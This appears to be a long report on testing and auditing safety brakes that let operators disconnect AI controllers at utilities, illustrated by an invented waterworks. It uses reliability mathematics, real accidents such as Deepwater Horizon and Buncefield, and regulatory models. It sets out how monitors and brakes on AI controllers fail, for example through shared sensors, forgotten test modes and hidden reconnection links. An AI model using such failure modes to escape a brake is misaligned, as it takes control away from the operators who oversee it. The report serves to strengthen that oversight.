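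An update can make an adequate test inadequate without affecting the brake. Suppose the new version makes more mistakes, so staff need the brake once a year instead of once every two years. To keep failed emergencies to one in a hundred years, the utility now needs a PFD of 0.01 instead of 0.02. At 90 per cent coverage, the failures that the test can't find already contribute 0.01, so no test interval is short enough. An operator should therefore monitor how often it needs the brake as well as how often the brake passes.

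### How much a good record says about the AI itself

If operators could show that an AI controller almost never makes a dangerous mistake, they could accept a less reliable brake. Littlewood and Strigini examined how far a record of trouble-free operation can support such a claim. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a certain time, t₀, without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

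t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a year without a failure, the chance of another failure-free year is therefore only one half, and the chance of ten more is one in eleven. The companies at Yokkaichi reported that their AI ran stably for most of a year. On that evidence alone, an outsider should give it only even odds of running as long again without a failure. The plant's engineers know more than such an outsider, so they may have grounds for greater confidence, but the trouble-free running alone can't justify it.

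Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was about 70, so each improvement needed proportionally more testing. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixes can also introduce new faults, and the only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards.

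The two researchers were mainly concerned with very demanding targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, which no practical amount of testing could confirm. A brake that is allowed to fail once in 50 or 100 emergencies has a far easier target, and rig tests can show that its automatic parts meet it. Their argument is therefore a stronger reason not to rely on the AI controller itself than not to rely on the brake. They pointed out that British nuclear guidance already barred claims of a PFD better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Plants that needed a lower PFD had to add separate safety mechanisms.

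### Adding a simple brake to a complex one

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much a separate mechanism adds when it is very simple. They started with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that a program so complex had no faults, so it had to achieve a PFD of 1 in 1,000 instead. The second system is hard-wired and does much less, so its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

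In general, engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two devices to find the chance that both fail. Experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail together, because some situations are difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby avoided this problem by asking how likely it is that the simple device is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one emergency in which it would fail. Whether a device is perfect is a fact about the whole device, so it doesn't depend on which emergency has just occurred. They also assumed the worst, that an imperfect simple device fails every time the complex one does. If a is the chance that the complex device fails in an emergency and b is the chance that the simple one is imperfect, then

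PFD ≤ a × b

In practice, nobody knows a and b exactly, and doubts about one may spread to the other. An assessor who sees the complex device fail a test may wonder whether the designers misunderstood the hazard, in which case the simple device could be wrong as well. Littlewood and Rushby covered this by adding the probability of a fault that affects both devices, called s here:

PFD ≤ s + (1 − s) × a × b

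In their example, a is 1 in 1,000, b is 1 in 100 and s is 1 in 100,000, which gives a PFD of about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from shared faults, so improving either device would achieve little.

Shared faults would matter much more at the waterworks. Suppose its main brake, with its alarms and software, fails in 5 per cent of emergencies. The utility adds a simple relay that disconnects the AI whenever the separate gauge shows a pressure below 2.5 bar, and assessors put the chance that this relay is imperfect at 10 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 per cent. But both brakes transfer control of the pumps to the same fallback controller. If that controller fails in 2 per cent of emergencies, the total failure rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005, or about 2.5 per cent. The second brake is still worth having, but the utility should now work on the fallback controller.

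The two researchers recognised this limitation and considered the arrangement most suitable for systems with a safe state, such as a reactor that either device can shut down. For systems that have to keep running, they analysed a different arrangement, in which a simple monitor watches a complex controller and raises an alarm when the controller breaks a safety rule, so that another system can take over. A brake on an AI controller works more like this. The rate of undetected dangerous errors is at most the controller's error rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of errors from parts the controller and monitor share.

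For example, suppose the AI makes two dangerous errors a year and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. If the AI and monitor share nothing, at most 0.02 dangerous errors a year go undetected, or one every 50 years. If they share a sensor that causes one in five of the errors, as in the earlier example, the rate rises to about one every two and a half years. Separate sensors would therefore reduce undetected errors about twentyfold. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works to do this calculation, but someone has to estimate how often it makes dangerous errors.

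A second device also brings a second source of false alarms. In May 1997, pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the plane's monitoring equipment flagged its roll readings as implausibly fast. The readings were correct, but the equipment reset part of the electronics, temporarily blanking the pilots' main displays. Littlewood and Rushby observed that the monitor had worked as its designers specified. The mistake was to treat implausible readings as the sign of an electronic fault. At the waterworks, a false alarm would usually lose only some energy savings, but a poorly chosen threshold could disconnect the AI during a burst main, when staff are already busy.

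The most debatable part of the argument is whether anyone can estimate the chance that a device is perfect. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that mathematical proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. By 2012, Littlewood and Rushby considered chances of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for suitable software, but admitted that nobody had experience of assessing them. A single failed test also disproves the claim of perfection, and the device then has to be replaced entirely. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to "quasi-perfect" devices. For a relay with one threshold, a 10 per cent chance of imperfection seems cautious. An AI system that monitors another AI system would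 not qualify, because it is too complex for anyone to check completely.

ISO/IEC's technical report covers the same general arrangement, in which conventional safety functions guard equipment that an AI controls. It separates such AI into two groups. The first can affect a safety function indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act, while the second is separated well enough to have no effect. The waterworks AI would probably be in the first group, even with a completely separate brake, because it can change how often staff need to stop it.

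The technical report sets no requirements, so an operator can't be certified against it. The first part of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards institute. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the series is finished, regulators will have to work out for themselves how IEC 61508 and 61511 apply to AI controllers.

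### Can design analysis replace some of the tests?

The designers' analysis of a brake and the supplier's experience of building similar ones can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the brake is either sound or has a design fault that makes it fail in 10 per cent of emergencies, and the utility wants the chance of a fault to be no more than 1 per cent. If the utility initially puts that chance at 50 per cent, it needs 44 passes. If a careful design review has already lowered the chance to 10 per cent, it needs only 23.

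But the result depends heavily on how good the review was. If the reviewers claim to be 99 per cent sure, the utility needs no tests, and the safety case depends entirely on their opinion. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with very high targets, where an observer must be almost convinced before testing starts. A regulator should therefore ask what the reviewers' confidence is based on, particularly if they work for the supplier.

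A supplier's good record is weaker evidence that its next brake will work than it seems. If all five of its previous brakes met their targets, and nothing else is known about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86 per cent, chance of doing so. This estimate assumes the new brake is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later explored, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, how operating experience with earlier systems could support a claim that a new one is free of faults, but the first AI controllers in a sector have few earlier systems to provide that experience.

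A mathematical proof can establish more than a good test record can, but it applies to a description of the brake and its surroundings. A proof that the fallback rules always keep the reservoir above 20 per cent guarantees nothing if the town uses more water than the proof assumes. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence makes an assessor only somewhat more confident.

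Analysis is most useful for finding particular faults and choosing what to test. An engineer could read through the fallback rules in an afternoon and find a valve that has no rule, whereas random tests might miss it for years. The earlier calculation of how quickly the reservoir would empty on a hot day showed, without a 24-hour test, that one pump was not enough.

The waterworks could combine these methods. Its engineers could review the rules for every pump and valve, then run several hundred tests on the rig under randomly chosen conditions after each update to the AI. A thorough live test once a year would check the real equipment. The weakest evidence would still be about the staff who have to notice a problem and decide to stop the AI. With two surprise drills a year, the utility would need more than 14 years to collect even the 29 passes that rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent.

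## Why have safety systems that passed their tests failed in real emergencies?

Most of the safety systems described below passed their tests and then failed because the emergency was harder than the test. A test may leave out a part that only an emergency uses, take place in mild weather, or cover only one device when an emergency would require many at once. Sometimes the test causes the failure, because a technician leaves the device disabled afterwards. None of these cases involved a brake on an AI controller in a utility, although one involved driverless cars.

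### Deepwater Horizon: the circuit nobody had to test

In April 2010 Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas rose up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves and hydraulic clamps on the seabed, should have sealed the well. As a last resort, a pair of blades called the blind shear ram could cut through the drillpipe and close the hole. The crew could close the blades from the rig. If an explosion cut off the rig's power, communications and hydraulic supply, a "deadman" system on the seabed was meant to close them automatically.

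BP and Transocean tested the preventer's everyday parts every week. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) found that these tests could not reveal the faults in the preventer's emergency systems. A crew could meet the weekly requirement by closing the blades with a low-pressure control, but the deadman system used a separate high-pressure one. Neither US rules nor the industry's recommended practices required testing the deadman system. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that if the deadman system's sensors, batteries or electronics failed, the first sign would be that the system didn't work when needed.

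The deadman system had two control pods, blue and yellow, and needed only one of them, but both had hidden faults. In the blue pod, loose and misplaced wires probably produced a false signal that the rig had lost contact. The pod then stayed on alert, running on its own battery, until the battery went flat some time before the accident. In the yellow pod, a valve had two electric coils so that one could open it if the other failed. The coils were miswired and worked against each other, which kept the valve shut when both had power. But a weak battery in that pod left one coil without power, and the other coil opened the valve. The weak battery cancelled out the wiring fault, so the blades probably did close.

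The blades still failed to seal the well. The drillpipe had buckled and part of it lay beyond their edge, so they punctured the pipe without cutting right through it. Oil and gas began to flow again, minutes after the crew had stopped them by closing a different part of the preventer. The board concluded that closing that part had probably caused the buckling. It sealed the space around the pipe, which left the pressure inside the pipe much higher than the pressure outside, and a pipe that isn't perfectly straight can bend under such a difference. Other investigators explained the bending differently, and it was also disputed whether the blades had closed that day. The board had test results that most of the others lacked, but it presented its account only as the most likely one.

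The weekly tests could not have revealed the problem with the pipe because crews test the blades with nothing between them, partly to avoid the damage that cutting pipe does to the blades. Tests without pipe also missed a simpler weakness. Until the day of the accident, the rig had been drilling with 6⅝-inch pipe, which was too thick for the blades to cut reliably.

The blowout preventer also depended on the crew noticing trouble early, because it may be unable to close against a strong flow. The board thought it difficult to expect fewer than one failure in 100 uses when the system relied on a person, however good the equipment.

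After the accident, US rules required operators to test the deadman system on the rig and again on the seabed. The board pointed out that a preventer with the same wiring faults could still pass these tests if its batteries were fresh. Each of the two pods contained two computers, and any one of the four could complete the sequence, so the crew would see the blades close even if the other three had failed. Cameron, the manufacturer, had a better procedure in its factory, where testers tried each computer separately. They also cut the power and the hydraulic pressure one at a time, to check that the system waited until both were lost. The blue pod's wiring fault would have triggered the system too early.

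The rules have become stricter since. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, as it stood in August 2026, requires operators to work the shear rams every 14 days and to include diagrams of the actual circuits in their procedures for testing the deadman system. A companion section, *What are the requirements for a subsea BOP system?*, requires that staff on the rig be able to monitor the pods' batteries. It also requires the blowout preventer to have two shear rams and to be able to move the whole pipe into the path of the blades.

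These changes address most of what the board found. The passage on deadman tests still doesn't require crews to test each computer separately, although the rules also incorporate API Standard 53, an industry standard with its own test requirements.

The rules have also changed direction. The offshore regulator, BSEE, said that a 2019 revision had weakened parts of its 2016 rule, and it reversed some of those changes in 2023. In February 2026 it proposed to relax the rule again, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. One change would give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a preventer failure.

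The board had found a similar gap in testing after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Technicians there tested a high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The alarm worked each time, but the float had a defect that probably stopped it working properly in liquid. The alarm's manufacturer recommended testing it by raising the liquid level, which would have tested the float as well.

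The invented waterworks could easily make both mistakes. If it tested a low-pressure alarm by typing a false reading into the control system, the alarm would sound, but the test would not check the gauge. Staff might also press the stop button every month but never test the automatic rule that disconnects the AI when its signal stops, even though the button and the rule may share little besides the words "AI off" on the screen.

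### Buncefield: a test that left the switch disabled

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a large tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. Shortly after three in the morning, the tank's gauge stuck while the petrol kept rising. Three alarms relied on that gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate high-level switch should have shut the valves automatically, but it didn't work either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5.37, and the vapour exploded soon after six. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

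The switch was less than 18 months old, and contractors had tested it periodically. But the way they left it after testing made it effectively useless, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators for major hazard sites. A technician could lift a test lever on the switch to imitate a full tank and check that the alarm sounded. In normal use the lever had to stay level, and only a padlock held it there. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a lower position, in which the switch could not respond to rising petrol.

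The contractor's staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. In an earlier design, a notch held the lever in place, so the padlock was an extra. The manufacturer removed the notch but didn't make clear to users that the padlock was now essential.

Another test of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the switch worked for as long as the technician held the lever up, and letting go could disable it again. The depot staff's doubts about the switch were better evidence than its test results. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the staff had no confidence in the switch even though maintenance tests showed it working.

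The formula λT/2 from the previous section leaves out this kind of failure. Suppose a technician at the waterworks forgets to switch the brake back on after one test in 100. The brake then stays off until the next test, which adds 0.01 to the probability of failure on demand, whatever the interval between tests. If the test finds every hidden failure, the total probability would be 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020 with yearly testing and 0.0008 + 0.010, or about 0.011, with monthly testing. Once tests are frequent, adding more brings almost no benefit, because each one is another chance to leave the brake off.

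The simplest remedy is to inspect the brake before touching it and have a second person inspect it after the test. If the Buncefield technicians had recorded the lever's position when they arrived, somebody might have asked why it was hanging down. A better remedy is to change the design, as the manufacturer did after the accident by adding a pin that stops the lever from falling even if nobody fits the padlock.

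Regulators, companies and trade unions also agreed on higher standards for all large petrol stores in Britain, and the regulators monitored the upgrades. HSE's *Buncefield response* describes the resulting guidance, which covers all 25 of the investigation board's recommendations.

The software equivalent of the lever could be a test mode in which the local controller records stop commands but doesn't carry them out. A technician might turn it on to avoid disturbing the water supply, then forget to turn it off. The brake would be disabled, though the screen might look normal. The equivalent of the pin would be a rule that makes the local controller reject all AI commands while test mode is on. If the technician then forgot to turn off test mode, the utility would lose some energy savings, and staff would soon notice that the AI wasn't running.

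### Texas: backup generators in the cold

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. Grid operators therefore pay some stations to keep "blackstart" generators, which can start without the grid and help restore power after a blackout. Owners test these generators periodically, but a successful start on a mild day doesn't show that a generator will start in a deep freeze, when its pipes may freeze and its fuel supply may fail.

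A severe cold spell in February 2021 nearly forced Texas to rely on its blackstart generators, which restart the grid after a total collapse. For over two days, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation out of service. That was nearly half of the state's highest winter demand that year, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the grid-reliability body. To prevent a complete collapse, grid operators in the region cut off 23,418 megawatts of customers' demand, the largest deliberate cut in US history. More than half of the Texas blackstart generators had outages or other trouble at some point in the freeze. The grid stayed up, so it is not known whether the others could have restarted it.

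The inquiry also found that 81 per cent of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit, according to Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. An owner who compared the forecast with the specification would have expected those units to keep running. Only a trial in real cold, or a close inspection of the exposed pipes and sensors, would have shown that they could fail.

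Fuel shortages added to the problem of frozen equipment. At the worst moment, 51,173 megawatts of generating capacity were unavailable. In T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event*, ERCOT attributes 54 per cent of that to the weather and another 12 per cent to fuel limitations. A generator could have passed every start test with plenty of fuel and still been unable to run in the emergency because it had none.

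Cold is particularly dangerous for backup equipment because it affects every unit at once. If ten generators each fail to start one time in 20, for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least half of them fail together is about 1 in 16,000. If a freeze raises each generator's chance of failure to one in two, that chance rises to 62 per cent. A grid operator relying on the owners' test records could therefore badly misjudge its reserves even if the records were completely accurate.

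That August, the federal regulator approved a new standard requiring generator owners to have cold-weather plans that cover freeze protection, fuel and operating temperatures (S&P Global, 2021). The inquiry's November report recommended also requiring owners to protect specific components, retrofit existing units and write a corrective plan after any cold-weather outage. The standard applied to generators in general, and a plan is weaker evidence that a generator will work in the cold than starting it in January. But before the freeze, over 20 Texas power plants had no winter plan, even though existing standards recommended one.

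A storm or heatwave could cause an AI controller to make the erratic decisions that RAND warned about, and also make the fallback controller's task harder.

### San Francisco: many cars asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, some of them during a ride.

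Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

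Delays can build up suddenly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, for example, that ten people answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day five requests arrive each minute, and a car rarely has to wait. If a power cut raises the number to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After an hour it holds 300 cars, and a new request has to wait 15 minutes. In a test with one car, or with fifty, requests would have been answered in half a minute.

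Each car's response was reasonable on its own, because stopping is usually safer when a car can't determine whether a junction is clear. But a street full of stopped cars can block fire engines and ambulances, so a safe state for one car may not be safe for the city. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam might have meant moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

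Lost communications may have made the delays worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, and described the danger when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog and did not mention the networks. The remedies differ, because hiring more remote staff doesn't help a car that can't reach them. An investigator would need the cars' connection records to tell how much each problem contributed.

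Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should shorten the queue, but partly by reducing how often people check, and those checks were a safeguard. The company also promised to revise its emergency plans and training for police and fire crews.

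These were the company's own measures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

Robotaxis are a limited guide to waterworks, because a car can usually pull over while a water network has to keep running, and a utility manages a few dozen pumps and valves rather than a fleet in traffic. But utilities have the same problem when sites share helpers. In the earlier example, a technician took 41 minutes at night to reach and open one valve. If two sites lost their AI at the same time and the same technician then had to drive another 20 minutes and spend 15 minutes on the second valve, the second site would wait 76 minutes,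 even though each site could have passed its own drill.

### Which of these failures are likelier with AI controllers?

Nobody has recorded enough failures of safety brakes on AI controllers to measure how common each cause is. The comparison in this table is therefore a judgement based on how AI controllers differ from ordinary industrial equipment.

| Cause | Possible form at the waterworks | Compared with ordinary equipment |
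|---|---|---|
| The test leaves out part of the brake | Staff test the stop button but never the automatic disconnection | Likelier, because updates can add commands and functions that the old test doesn't cover |
| A technician leaves the brake disabled | The local controller stays in test mode | Could go either way, since a software setting is easy to forget but also easy to monitor |
| The emergency is harsher than the test | The fallback takes over in a heatwave with a main burst | Likelier, because unusual conditions can also cause the AI's mistakes |
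| Many brakes have to work at once | A faulty update reaches every customer on the same night | Much likelier |
| The brake loses its power or communications | A storm cuts the data link and the pumping station's power | Likelier if the AI runs in a distant data centre |

The greatest difference is how many brakes might have to work at once. Ordinary pumps wear out at different times. Suppose 20 waterworks each need to stop their AI about once every two years, for unrelated reasons. Two would need to do so on the same day only about once every eight years, and a supplier with two specialists on call could help both. But if all 20 use the same AI and the supplier sends out a faulty update, all 20 may need help within the hour. Testing each brake separately would not reveal that the supplier has too few specialists.

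The supplier could update one waterworks first and wait a week before updating the others, which should limit many faulty updates to a single site. The utilities could also hold a joint exercise in which they all report at once that they have disconnected the AI. Most of the exercise can be done on paper, by listing the technicians, specialists and telephone lines each site expects to use and checking whether any appear on more than one site's list.

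Loss of power or communications is easier to deal with. With the "all is well" signal described earlier, losing the data link starts the brake instead of disabling it. The deadman system on the Deepwater Horizon followed the same principle, but it had a flat battery. The waterworks should therefore run the local controller on its backup battery for as long as a real power cut might last, because a "battery fitted" light doesn't show how much charge is left.

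Omitting a part from the test is a more troublesome problem with AI, because new omissions can appear without anyone at the utility doing anything. The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had been in use since 2001, and a careful engineer could have listed its circuits once and used the list for years. An AI supplier may add a new way of sending commands in a routine update. If the supplier doesn't tell the utility, the safety brake will still pass the old test, which doesn't cover the new commands.

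### Do these cases make safety systems look worse than they are?

Investigators study accidents, so their reports overrepresent the failures of safety equipment. If the Buncefield switch had closed the valves that night, there would have been no official report on it. These reports can explain how tested devices fail, but not how often, because that also requires a count of the times the devices worked.

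Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, but it didn't publish how many cars waited too long, so outsiders can't work out the real success rate. Even a 99 per cent success rate wouldn't show that the system was reliable enough, because about 70 crossings would still have gone wrong, and 70 stopped cars in the wrong places could block a good part of a city.

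Emergency diesel generators at US nuclear power stations are better suited to this kind of comparison, because the stations record successful starts as well as failures. The generators power the cooling equipment if a station loses its grid connection. In a normal monthly test, staff may warm and lubricate the engine beforehand, bring it up to speed gradually and run it under load for about an hour. In an emergency, it typically has to reach full speed in about ten seconds, start powering one large pump after another, and perhaps run for days. Stations therefore also test fast starts and, less often, simulate a loss of grid power. They can't do the harshest tests every month, because fast starts from cold wear out the engines. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged stations to do fewer of these starts.

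Under the commission's 1988 guidance, a generator should have a success rate above 95 per cent over its last 100 starts. Stations have generally met that standard, which suggests that regular testing can keep an emergency device in good order. But nearly all of those starts are tests rather than real emergencies. If two of the 100 were emergencies, and the generator failed in both but passed every test, its success rate would still be 98 per cent. The combined rate is therefore a poor guide to how a generator will perform in an emergency, unless the tests closely resemble one.

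Counting failures in emergencies separately from failures in tests leaves very few emergencies to study at any one site. If a device fails in 1 per cent of tests but 5 per cent of emergencies, it has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 emergencies without failing. In that case, its owner would see no sign that it performs worse in emergencies than in tests.

Operators of AI controllers could learn more by combining their records of real emergencies. By the calculation in the previous section, 29 successes in a row are enough to rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent. One waterworks that needs its brake once every two years would take 58 years to collect them. Twenty waterworks with the same brake would take about three years, provided that their emergencies were separate events and that they all reported failures as well as successes.

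## Who should run the tests, and who should audit them?

The operator should run most of the tests, because only its staff know the plant well enough to disturb it safely. But an outside verifier should watch at least one full test a year, preferably one that the operator didn't choose. Every few years, the regulator should direct a larger exercise that the AI supplier must join. No country seems to divide the work this way for infrastructure AI yet, but share trading, offshore drilling, banking and nuclear security provide precedents for each part, as well as some warnings.

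### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Pumps, valves, alarms, staff rotas and the local controller's records | The plant, the fallback rules and the timing of tests | How the AI model works and when the supplier alters it |
| AI supplier | Model versions, and every connection it uses to reach the plant | The model and its updates | Whether the real valves move and the staff react |
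| Cloud host | Servers, network and backup power | Where and whether the software runs | What the software controls |
| Independent verifier | Whatever a contract or a law lets it see | Nothing, unless it runs the test itself | Everyday habits at the plant |
| Regulator | Records from many operators | The rules, and sometimes the operator's equipment by order | Technical detail, if it has few specialists |

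The invented waterworks can test much of its brake alone. It owns the local controller, so its engineers can shut the AI out and watch what the pumps do. But the supplier might have a monitoring service that restarts any controller that goes offline, through a link the utility doesn't know about. The brake could then pass a ten-minute test even if the service reconnected the AI a minute later.

The utility can't test the supplier's end of the connection by itself either. It can't check whether the supplier could withdraw a faulty update at night. It also can't switch off the data centre for a drill, because other customers' software runs there too. Its contract with the supplier therefore has to provide for the test, including a list of every connection, notice of updates and supplier staff on hand during the test.

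### The operator tests itself

Self-testing is cheap, and the staff who do it know the equipment's faults, such as which valve sticks. They can stop a test at once if the pressure falls and try again the next week. But they work for managers who want the brake to pass with as little disruption as possible.

EU share-trading firms test themselves under fairly detailed rules. Their algorithms send orders to exchanges faster than anyone can follow, so each firm needs a "kill functionality". Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange it is connected to, and to identify the algorithm and the trader responsible for each order.

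Once a year the firm assesses its own systems. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors check the report if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then fix any problems the report identifies. As part of the assessment, the firm stress-tests its controls, including the kill function, at twice the highest volumes of messages and trades in the previous six months. Regulators can ask for details of the tests, but only the firm's own staff are required to check them.

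The US market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, relies more on the broker's chief executive, who must certify that the broker's controls comply with the rule. The broker must also review those controls every year.

That rule already applied to Knight Capital, a large US broker, when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function, unused for years, which the new type of order switched on. While handling 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of orders to the market. Before trading opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking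 for the cause, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million. It found that the firm had no adequate procedures to guide staff through such an incident and relied on its technology team to find the fault while trading continued. It also found that year's chief-executive certificate defective because it covered the firm's processes but did not state that its controls complied. Requiring a signature makes one person answerable, but that person may know no more than the internal reviewers did. An outsider who asked Knight's staff to show how they would stop the router might have quickly discovered that they had no plan.

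Stopping is also easier for a trading firm than for a utility such as a waterworks, which must still supply its town after cancelling every command. Once the firm has cancelled its orders, it stops adding to its losses, although it still owns the shares it has bought.

### The supplier tests its part

An AI supplier can test things that its customers can't reach, and it can do so once for all of them. If 20 waterworks use the same AI, one trial of withdrawing an update is useful to all 20. But the supplier could lose 20 contracts over a bad result, so it has little reason to look hard for one. Its tests also end at its own equipment, so it would count a stop command as a success when the command reached the pumping station, even if one of the valves there had no fallback rule.

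Cloud companies partly solve this problem by hiring an accountancy firm to examine their security controls and giving customers the resulting report, known as SOC 2. These reports usually list the controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. A utility could ask its AI supplier for a similar list of the tests that the utility has to run itself.

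The trading rules also let a firm use a vendor's test environment. Under the British version, in the handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, the firm keeps "full responsibility" for testing its systems and making any changes they need, so it cannot blame the vendor. The same rule would be hard on a small water company whose supplier refused to hand over its test results, so regulators might have to make sharing those results a condition of selling AI controllers to utilities.

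### An independent verifier tests or watches

An outside verifier may notice faults that the site's staff overlook, such as an alarm that shares a sensor with the AI, partly because it has seen the same faults at other plants. But it also costs money, knows less about the site than the people it is checking, and may see only what they show it.

Companies drilling offshore in the United States must have an independent third party verify their blowout preventers, the equipment that failed on the Deepwater Horizon. The verifier must confirm, among other things, that the preventer's blades can cut the pipe the rig will use. The drilling company chooses and pays the verifier, which can be an engineering firm, a registered professional engineer or a classification society, the kind of organisation that inspects ships.

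The regulator has changed how closely it controls that choice. Its 2016 rule would have limited the work to organisations it had approved, but the 2019 revision dropped that condition. Since 2023, companies have had to send the regulator their verifier's qualifications. They must also give 72 hours' notice of certain tests so that an inspector can attend, and submit the results within 72 hours if none does. This last rule would suit infrastructure AI well because it requires little of the regulator, and the operator can never be sure that a test will go unobserved.

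The comparison is weaker in what the verifier checks. A verifier can compare a pipe's thickness with the results of cutting tests, and the finding holds until somebody changes the pipe or the blades, but an AI supplier may change its model several times between visits.

### The regulator runs the exercise

Exercises that the regulator directs are the hardest for operators to rig. A regulator can also test many sites at once, which no single operator can do. But it needs skilled staff, can't visit often, and may be partly to blame if an exercise does damage.

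The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025, gives regulators a large role in testing but doesn't require them to run the tests. Regulators choose which companies must undergo a "threat-led penetration test", and each chosen company must normally repeat it at least every three years. Only a few managers at the company know about the test, and they can halt it. One team researches who might attack the company and how, and another imitates those attackers on its live systems for at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the testers and the company's defenders review what happened together, and the company plans repairs.

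The authority approves the scope in advance, follows the test and then certifies that the bank carried it out properly. A bank whose defences failed badly can still receive the certificate, so it has less reason to make the test easy. A certificate for a brake test could work the same way, provided the operator also had to fix the faults the test found.

DORA also requires a bank to make sure a supplier takes part if the test covers the supplier's systems. Where a test could harm the supplier's other customers, several banks can run a joint test led by one of them. The 20 waterworks could do the same with their AI supplier. The live part would need much tighter limits than at a bank, because a utility can't undo a water outage, while a bank can often correct a wrong payment the next day.

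The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, goes further with its "force-on-force" exercises at nuclear power stations. Mock attackers with laser weapons try to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, and the station's guards try to stop them. NRC staff plan the attacks and judge the outcome. A second shift of guards with real weapons protects the station during the exercise, much as someone would have to stand by the valve in a live drill at the waterworks. A 2005 law required the NRC to hold such exercises at each station at least every three years. Stations get weeks of notice, so the exercises show how well guards fight when they have had time to prepare.

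In 2004 the industry's trade association, rather than the NRC, hired the mock attackers. They came from Wackenhut, a security company that also supplied the guards at nearly half of the country's nuclear power stations. The attackers would often be testing their own employer's guards, and if they succeeded, the company could lose a contract. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised this conflict of interest that year. The NRC replied that it designed and judged the exercises itself and that nobody would attack the station where they normally worked. The 2005 law then required the NRC to limit conflicts of interest.

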